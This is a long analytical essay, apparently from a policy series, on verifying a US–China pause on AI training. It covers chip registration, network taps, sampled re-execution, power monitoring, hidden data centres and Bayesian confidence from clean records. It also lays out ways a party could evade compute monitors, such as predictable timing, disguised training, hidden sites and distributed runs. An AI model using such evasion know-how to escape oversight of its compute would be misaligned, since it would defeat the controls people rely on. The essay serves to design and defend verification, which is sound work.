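An international inspectorate could help too, if it told governments only whether each party was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both governments would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep spies out. After what happened in Iraq, China would have good reason to worry about spies.

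Threats of sabotage make inspections harder to agree on. If the United States had publicly threatened to disable Chinese data centres that crossed some line, Beijing would be less willing to show Americans how those data centres worked. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead governments toward inspections, but under Coe and Vaynman's theory it could also give them a reason to refuse. Mazarr's proposal that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects fits better with inspections, if the governments would believe each other.

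The United States and China might not be equally worried about inspections exposing their secrets. During the Cold War, American officials thought the Soviet Union could already learn a lot about the United States because American society was open, so the United States tended to ask for inspections and the Soviet Union tended to resist them. Something similar could happen with China, which has a less open press. But American companies lead in AI and may have more secrets worth stealing, so the strongest objections could come from the United States.

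### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are too few to support firm conclusions, especially since they differ in many ways besides monitoring. Compliance with the ozone treaty may have recovered after the violation because scientists could measure CFC-11, because foam makers had alternatives, or because China had little to gain from defending a few illegal factories. All three factors were present at once, so their effects can't be separated.

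Governments also chose which agreements to sign. The great powers limited battleships but not aircraft because they could observe only the construction of battleships. The United States accepted a biological weapons ban without inspections after deciding that it did not need the weapons. If governments mostly sign agreements that they can verify, or whose failure they can tolerate, the record is weaker evidence about a deep AI agreement that they could neither verify well nor tolerate being broken.

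Violations that nobody discovered are also missing from the record. Iraq's programme came fully to light because Iraq lost a war, and the Soviet one largely because a scientist defected. Other treaties may look successful because no similar event exposed violations. The record may therefore overstate both how often states complied in good faith and how well inspections worked.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in who builds it. Governments own their missiles and know roughly how many they have, but private companies build frontier AI, so a government might sincerely report that its country was complying when one of its companies was not. Of the four cases, CFC-11 is the closest to AI in this respect, because the Chinese government apparently had to find and stop private violators. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides a precedent for inspecting private firms, as international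 inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants under it since 1997. But competitors mostly know how to make those plants' products already, while an AI company's methods may be its main advantage.

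## What compute monitoring can show about declared data centres

Inspectors at an AI data centre need an equivalent of the sensor at the INF missile factory. They must be able to check that a party is keeping to a limit on training without learning how its models work, even if the party is trying to fool them. Researchers have proposed several systems for this since 2023, and engineers are now building small versions. All of these systems require the party to have declared the data centre and let the equipment in.

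### Why chips

Unlike data and algorithms, a chip can be in only one place at a time, and it has a serial number. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Governments could therefore register each new chip as it left the factory and record every later sale.

Counting chips also tells inspectors the most training a data centre could have done, because it cannot do more computing than its chips can at full speed. But even 10,000 H100s could far exceed the cap in MIRI's draft treaty within a month. To enforce the cap, inspectors also need to know what the chips were doing.

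### Counting and sealing the chips

Suppose the company that runs the new data centre in northern China says that last month it ran only inference (using a trained model, for instance to answer users' questions) and no large training run. American inspectors want to check this, while Chinese inspectors check a matching claim about a data centre in Texas.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the basic scheme. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, compare serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. A company that does not want foreigners in its building could remove the storage from the selected servers and send them to a neutral site. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has added, removed or rewired chips.

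None of this requires new technology. It convinces the inspectors that the count is right, but other governments have to trust the inspectors.

### Recording what the chips did

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip interrupts the chip at random moments and copies whatever part of a model is in memory. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in a harmless model just before each copy. The owner must later produce a training record that explains every copy.

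Many chips already in use lack the security features that monitoring needs, and an owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat those features anyway. Monitoring software also cannot reliably distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so Shavit would leave some chips unmonitored.

Some newer designs put the recorder outside the chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from August, proposes dividing a data centre into groups of chips and monitoring every connection between a group and the outside. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Checking training would require larger groups, perhaps a whole cluster, or monitoring the much faster links inside them. A network tap copies all the data passing through a cable, including users' questions, the model's answers, files and engineers'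 commands.

The tap sends the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each batch of these data, not the data themselves. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data, and changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, there is no known practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find other data that match it. The company therefore keeps the data but cannot change them later without being caught.

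Both governments receive and store every hash. The company calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which reassures it that the tap is sending nothing else. The company also keeps an index of which job each batch belongs to. Both sides now know that a fixed record exists, but the inspectors do not yet know what is in it.

### Re-running a sample

At the end of the month, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The company must feed the matching data into a few computers in a guarded room inside the data centre, with no outside connection except for the inspectors' requests and the final verdict. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the company fails the check. Otherwise the computers load the model that the company says it used, give it the same question and check whether the answer matches. If it does, the company's description of that piece of work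 was almost certainly true.

Inspectors can check a permitted training run in a similar way. The owner saves a copy of the model's weights every *k* steps. The inspectors' computers start from one saved copy, repeat the next *k* steps with the declared data, and compare their result, W′, with the owner's next saved copy, W. They accept it if

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

which means that the distance between the two sets of weights is smaller than a chosen tolerance, ε. Repeating a few segments costs far less than repeating the whole run. Shavit adapted this from earlier research on how developers could prove that they had trained a particular model.

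A cheater might report one forbidden run as several short, permitted ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce. Owners could also be required to hash their data and settings before training, without knowing when the chips will make copies.

Other researchers have fooled the original method, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. Cankaya would start with checks on inference and rely on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready.

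### When the answers differ slightly

Re-running a computation honestly does not always give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can affect the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

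AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are processing together. Because the chips round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change which word a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Inspectors can allow a margin for this, as Shavit does, but a cheater may be able to hide within it. Cankaya proposes that the company instead record everything that determines the order of the additions. Of these factors, only the number of requests processed together changes during inference, so the company would have to log one extra whole number per step.

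*Verde* (2025) describes how to settle disputes about long calculations. When two computers get different results, they find the step where the results diverge, and then the single operation within that step. A referee has to repeat only that operation.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires every piece of software in the data centre to support it, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that much inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

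### How many checks

If 1% of the company's work units are false, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰. (A work unit might be one answered question.) The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The chance of catching a false unit depends on the share of units that are false and hardly at all on the total number of units. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching at least one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

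The smallest share of hidden work that inspectors need to detect depends on the size of the data centre. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would take up about 1% of their work. If every unit represents the same amount of computing, and a false unit always fails when checked, 300 checks a month would probably expose the run. Spreading it over a year would hardly help the cheater. The false share would fall to about 0.08%, but the inspectors would make 3,600 checks in that time and still have about a 94% chance of catching it.

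Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine under the earlier scheme, in which the chips store the record. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, examining the numbers of chips below would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of the run | Chips to examine each year |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 |
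| 10²⁵ FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |

A low cap on training compute takes far more work to enforce than a high one. For training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could cover every AI chip in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Large numbers of checks also produce false alarms. If one honest check in 1,000 fails because of a software bug or a faulty chip, 300 checks a month will produce at least one failure in about a quarter of months. An agreement that ended at the first failure would not last long. Inspectors could respond to a failure by running another 3,000 checks. They would find about three failures if the company was honest, but about 33 if it had also faked 1% of its work. If it had faked only 0.1%, they would find about six, which could easily be bad luck.

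Commenters on Cankaya's draft raised a similar problem with the AI programs that would look for forbidden uses of permitted models. These programs would make mistakes, and a cheater could pass off real violations as false alarms until the inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya accepts that the parties need an agreed procedure for deciding whether each failure was an error or cheating, but has not yet designed one.

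### Spare capacity

A matching answer shows that the chips did the declared work, but they may also have done other work. The same chips could answer users' questions and, when demand is low, train a forbidden model.

Inspectors can add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It is hard to do exactly because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may actually use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could overstate how much it repeated and use the leftover compute for something forbidden.

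Slow connections between groups of chips would limit how much computing power could be combined in one training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. As an illustration, a group that generates 100,000 tokens a second sends out less than a megabyte a second. If several groups were training a 100-billion-parameter model together, each would normally have to share about 200 gigabytes of corrections after every step. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

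Anyone allowed to monitor the cables and networking equipment can confirm such a limit without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in less than a year. But it would hinder permitted uses such as generating video, and training methods that need less communication could undermine it. It also works only for a fairly high cap on training compute. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in three months, although they would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶.

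As another precaution, Cankaya suggests filling the machines' memory with random data and then testing whether they still hold it. A machine that has to hold all the random data has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the fast memory and hours for the disks. When the engineering firm Amodo Design first tried it, wiping one rack took about a day.

### Hiding the model from the inspectors

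To re-run a piece of work, the computers in the guarded room need the model's weights and the user's question, both of which the company wants to protect. Lawfare explains the general solution, in which the owner of private data runs an agreed program on that data. The other side sees only the result, but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Here the result might be just "pass" or "fail".

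That certainty requires equipment the other side trusts. Shavit proposes a small cluster of computers that both governments trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, similarly proposes a data centre that both have verified.

Cankaya doubts that rival governments could ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. After three decades of trying, nuclear arms controllers have built only extremely simple electronics that both sides trust.

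In Cankaya's design, each government brings its own computers, and a third party supplies another set. All the computers receive the same data and run the same check, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. The company sees everything the American computers send out, and it can re-send the signal at irregular times so that the timing carries no hidden message.

The only devices both sides must trust are simple optical parts and enclosures, though they must also trust the guarding of the room. A fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If the American computers were programmed to give different results from the others, each mismatch could still leak one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many mismatches to tolerate.

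Both governments receive the verdict, and each knows the other has received it. This is close to the joint report that could keep a pause from collapsing when each side doubts what the other believes. A country that had no computers in the room would have to trust a country that did.

Zero-knowledge proofs could convince outsiders as well. These proofs show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, and anyone can check them without seeing the private data. They are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

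But inspectors need proofs for only a sample of the work. For a model of that size, 100 chips in a data centre of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. The proofs would show only that an answer fits the traffic recorded by the taps, so they would not convince someone who suspected that the company had left a cable untapped.

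Some chips already have security features that can certify which model they have loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting held by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes the drawbacks. The features are not practical for the largest models, offer limited protection against someone who can physically attack the machine, and require users to trust the chip's maker. An American customer might accept a certificate from an American chip, but the Chinese government probably would not.

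### Six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues propose six verification layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The last column of the table is inferred from who would control the evidence.

| Layer | What it rests on | Main weakness | Whom it could convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that log their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker |
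| Network taps | Comparing the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Both parties, if each can check the equipment |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, plus re-running declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and has unsolved technical problems | Both parties, if they share the readings |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who are willing to report a violation | A secret project may have few staff, all of them loyal | Whoever receives the report |
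| Interviews | Staff who cannot lie without being noticed | Some people lie well | The interviewers |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Others find the evidence hard to check | The government that collected it |

Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each have a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. If all three layers depend on the same guard, whom the company might bribe, the chance could stay near 30%.

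Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. This is more plausible for taps and whistleblowers than for taps and sensors, because taps and sensors both rely on secure installation and trusted computers. Adding layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three independent layers each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 14% of the time.

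Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect that states could evade the chips, taps and sensors used for monitoring until the technology is much better. The three layers of verification that rely on people could start with little preparation.

### Access instead of technology

Governments that wanted an agreement before the equipment was ready could let inspectors see more. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long different methods would take to develop in a report dated November 2024:

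| Method | What inspectors need to see or do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the chips off | Check the power supply | Less than 1 year |
| Read the code that the chips run | See the code itself | No major research |
| Slow the links between groups of chips | Watch the cables and equipment | Less than 1 year |
| Learn the power pattern of approved work | See the code for a short time | Less than 2 years |
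| Re-run a sample of the work | Receive a verdict from trusted computers | 1–5 years |
| Add tamper-proof monitoring processors | Install them, then receive their reports | 2–5 years |

To monitor chips by their power use, an inspector first reads the code while the chips do approved work and records how much electricity they draw. After that, the inspector needs only the power readings, unless the pattern changes. An inspector who had never seen the code would be much easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart think a cheater could disguise training as inference by running perhaps 20% slower, which a government could easily accept.

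The quickest methods are the most disruptive or intrusive. Switching off chips stops useful work, and showing a rival the code could reveal how the models work. A government might accept either for a few months in an emergency but refuse it for two years.

### What exists in 2026

Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on what data centres compute within a few years, if they made a serious effort. They reached this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the agreement covers secret military work. Their comparison of what is possible now with what five years of serious effort could achieve includes these cases:

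| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The effort so far is small. IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, with shared test facilities and prize competitions.

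Amodo Design is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Cankaya. The pilot re-runs the chips' work using DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates small numerical differences. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommended starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

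AI companies have their own reasons to want some of this technology. A company that can prove which model produced an answer can also find out whether an employee or a hacker has tampered with the model. According to the account of the AViD workshop, Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype for this.

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing the most demanding test. Its announcement, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, describes fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. The institute's own team will try to defeat it by faking power readings, hiding messages in network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the plan of attack in advance and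 has promised to publish the results even if they are bad. The project is due to last 18 months, and the announcement contains no results.

Lucid aims to estimate from the power supply how much computing the chips have done, to within 10%. That would help spot large violations. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 10% of a month's work is about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap, so inspectors would still need to re-run samples to enforce a limit that low.

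Lucid also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that the algorithms for re-running work had improved greatly but most of the surrounding security had not. The review rated three areas as not on track: the security of the computers that re-run the work, the installation of taps, and the physical protection of sites. It also found that nobody had begun to test re-running systems by attacking them.

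Lucid says that its equipment is not good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000, and the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure that workers have installed each one correctly. Even a perfect version would reveal nothing about chips a party had not declared.

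## What monitoring can miss: undeclared chips and falling compute needs

The data centre in northern China could pass every inspection during the two-year pause while chips in a warehouse somewhere else trained a forbidden model. In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory work out how small a hidden site can be before nobody could expect to find it. They start from the principle that whenever someone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under monitoring. Governments then have three tasks:

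1. Keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work.
2. Make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
3. Find existing chips that someone has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, which focus on monitored chips. But they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Inspectors can still fall back on cutting the power at monitored sites, which works whether a site has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. However, a lower limit means more sites to supervise and higher costs.

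Making new AI chips depends on a handful of companies. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that even a future one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

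Expectations for chip tracking may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, roughly 3% of the world's stock. The comparison is a little unfair, because China does not help enforce American export controls, whereas under a treaty both governments would track each chip from the factory.

Governments have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they can't switch off a site they haven't found.

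### A million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives no definitive breakdown of that mix. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace most of the untraced chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million probably belongs to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips, so the figure is only a rough upper limit on how many a cheater could have hidden.

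Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI, citing press reports, describes a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites found equipment equal to about 86,000 and could not show where the rest had gone.

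A small error in the count is enough to matter. A register that was 99.5% complete would still miss 100,000 chips.

### What gives a site away

Analysts looking for AI data centres in satellite pictures search for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Cooling is the best clue, but it becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

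| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Ordinary sites that use similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are unusual on such a small building | An estimated 335–1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Thousands of data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
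| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, perhaps on a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone |

They also cite a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are very few, though the result fits what the cooling equipment would suggest. A program for searching a whole country would also have to avoid mistaking ordinary buildings for data centres. If it searched a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand innocent sites to visit.

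Sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable only if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government hiding a site could generate its own electricity and would be unlikely to file the public building permits that help Epoch AI find addresses. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judge in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that a state would be less likely to hide a site of that size at sea than underground or in a disguised industrial building.

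These limits are uncertain in both directions. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say they have not looked closely enough at deliberate concealment. They leave out consumer graphics chips, legal and political obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation.

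Some cheap checks could make undeclared chips harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors check the plans of declared data centres, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to make sure there are no secret rooms. Companies that sell specialised data centre equipment could also tell inspectors about unexplained orders.

### What a hidden site could do

At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second. At the same speed per chip, hidden sites of three sizes would finish a training run in these times:

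| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

Four of the eight proposals cap training compute. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest cap, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre each propose 10²⁷ and would require licences from 10²⁵.

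A site with 10,000 chips, which a determined government might be able to hide, could exceed the lowest ceiling in a few days and Al Ramiah's in a month. It could not reach 10²⁷ during a two-year pause, but a site with 100,000 chips could reach it in under ten months.

Miotti and Aguirre also want to limit how fast any one data centre can compute, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Satellites have a reasonable chance of spotting sites that large, so outsiders could monitor these limits much more easily than a ceiling of 10²⁴.

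In some ways, the calculation understates how hard cheating would be. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, data, and skilled staff who kept quiet. But it could start with a model that somebody else had already trained, which would save most of the work.

### Better algorithms

The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold gain, which is within this range.

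Suppose training a dangerous system today would take 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 hidden H100s for eight years. If training efficiency triples every year, a run started two years from now would need a ninth as much compute and take about ten and a half months. It would take two years if efficiency improved at the slow end of the range, and less than three months at the fast end.

The trend may be less regular than it appears from these numbers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but for tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only about 20-fold. This is reassuring about hobbyists but not about governments, because a single H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, and a hidden site with thousands of them would operate at a scale where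 the gains are large.

The same research attributes 72% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch from older networks to the transformer that language models now use. If the next big gain also arrives all at once, a limit that was safe might be too high within a year.

A treaty body could track falling compute needs by looking for new models that match an older model's abilities with less computing, which is how *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates. It could then lower the limit accordingly. But it would miss discoveries made in secret projects, because it would see only what developers had published.

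Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At the same ratios of computing power to electricity, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028. A cheater would benefit only if it could get new chips, so tracking chips from the factory also limits how powerful a small site can become.

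### Training spread over many sites

Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so the groups can be in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer uses several of its own clusters, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably choose distributed training.

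*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. Nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but if they keep improving, within a decade outsiders might no longer be able to detect frontier training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that developers could already exceed several legal and proposed limits using sites too small to require registration, though costs would rise steeply for the largest runs.

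MIRI has changed its draft treaty in response. The draft already banned such networks, but it required registration only for groups of chips faster than 16 H100s, so the owner of a small site that was discovered could have denied that it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment that also requires registration for groups with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By MIRI's estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. A secret frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that all the technicians would keep quiet.

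That seems right for very small sites. But a government willing to ignore the registration rule altogether could use a few sites with a thousand chips each. These would need far fewer people, and satellites might well miss them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China has a hidden site, and that American agencies would find such a site 80% of the time. In 100 situations like this, China would be cheating in 40, and the agencies would catch it in 32 and find nothing in the other 68. China would be complying in 60 of those 68, so finding nothing should raise American confidence that China is complying from 60% to 60/68, or about 88%.

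If h is the initial chance of cheating and q is the chance of detecting it, the chance that a party with a clean record is cheating anyway is

h(1 − q) / (1 − hq).

This assumes there are no false alarms. If q is only 20%, the agencies catch 8 of the 40 cheats and find nothing in 92 cases, so confidence rises only from 60% to 65%. In the example based on Carlsmith's numbers, a fairly hostile government needed 69% confidence to keep to the pause. It should therefore keep to the pause if its agencies are good at finding hidden sites and abandon it if they are poor, even though they have found nothing in either case.

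| Initial chance of cheating (h) | Confidence before monitoring | After a clean record, q = 20% | After a clean record, q = 80% | q needed to reach 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 95% | None |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 88% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 77% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 24% | 56% | 89% |

A suspicious government needs much better monitoring than a trusting one. Monitoring can also give it less reason to be suspicious, because a rival that expects a hidden site to be found is less likely to build one. A high q would then lower h.

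Nobody has measured q for hidden AI sites. For chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the chips diverted, with a plausible range of 10–80%. It chose this figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. With h at 40%, a q of 25% gives 67% confidence, just short of what the hostile government needs. Treaty inspectors should detect a larger share of hidden chips than journalists do, but a state should also be better than smugglers at hiding them.

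More years of clean records would raise confidence in compliance substantially only if the searches were independent. Five independent searches, each with a 20% chance of success, would together find a hidden site 67% of the time, so finding nothing would raise confidence to 82%. But a site that escaped the first search because it looks like a cold store will probably escape the next four too, and confidence will stay close to 65%.

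Even 88% leaves a one-in-eight chance that the rival is cheating. An article in War on the Rocks argues that domestic opponents of the agreement can use whatever doubt remains to demand more assurance, and that each extra measure may expose more secrets.

### Too small or too slow to matter

Defenders of an agreement can reply that it doesn't have to prevent every hidden project, as long as any that remain are too small or too slow to do harm before someone finds them. Plan A relies on this argument when it accepts that China may hide 1.5% of the chips.

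The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, gives the estimate behind their confidence. With a tenth of the computing power, the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development would last about six times as long, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1.5% of the chips would need about 26 years to do what everyone else could do in one, or between 10 and 44 years using the ends of the range. That agrees with the plan's claim that a secret project would need more than a decade.

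But 1.5% could be a lot of chips by the time governments signed a deal. A commenter on the list quotes a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, although someone points out in reply that this is before allowing for detection. If nobody found them, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. The project would be slow only in comparison with the much larger declared data centres that Plan A allows. Being slower may be enough to stop China from overtaking the United States, but it is less reassuring if the fear is that someone will lose control of a dangerous system, since that could happen to a project in second place.

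A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP during a two-year pause. This is 250 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, but that ceiling is deliberately low, and a run that exceeds it is not necessarily dangerous. The pause would still have served its purpose if dangerous systems needed more than 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody knows whether they do.

The reply also changes which q matters. If serious harm requires a site with 100,000 chips, Washington can ignore its poor chances of finding smaller sites, and its confidence might be near 88%. If 1,000 chips were enough, its confidence would be closer to 65%.

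Better algorithms gradually move an agreement from one case to the other. If efficiency triples every year, a violation that takes 100,000 chips today will take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A two-year pause might end before this became a serious problem, but a ten-year one would not.

Plan A is meant to slow the fall in compute needs by letting progress come mainly from more chips, because a secret project can learn about a new algorithm more easily than it can acquire a million chips. The AI Futures Project would also like to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought this far too weak and predicted that researchers would probably publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware unless governments restricted what they could share. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *Introducing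 Plan A* accepts that if a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous system, a deal between governments that don't trust each other would become impossible, since anyone could be hiding a few such computers.

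## Promises about safety practices, which counting chips cannot check

Suppose the two-year pause let companies keep using and improving smaller models as long as they did so safely. Each company would promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before using it, protect its weights from theft, restrict what it may do inside the company, and stop if nobody could make a convincing case that it was safe. Inspectors could account for every chip in China and the United States and still not know whether any company had kept these promises.

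### Why safety work leaves little trace in compute

Running a model takes about 2 × parameters operations per token, a third of what training takes. Putting a billion tokens of test questions and answers through the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/30,000 of the compute used to train it. Compute accounting is much too coarse to show whether a company ran the tests. Guarding weights takes hardly any computing, and chips do the same work whether or not the engineer using a model has permission.

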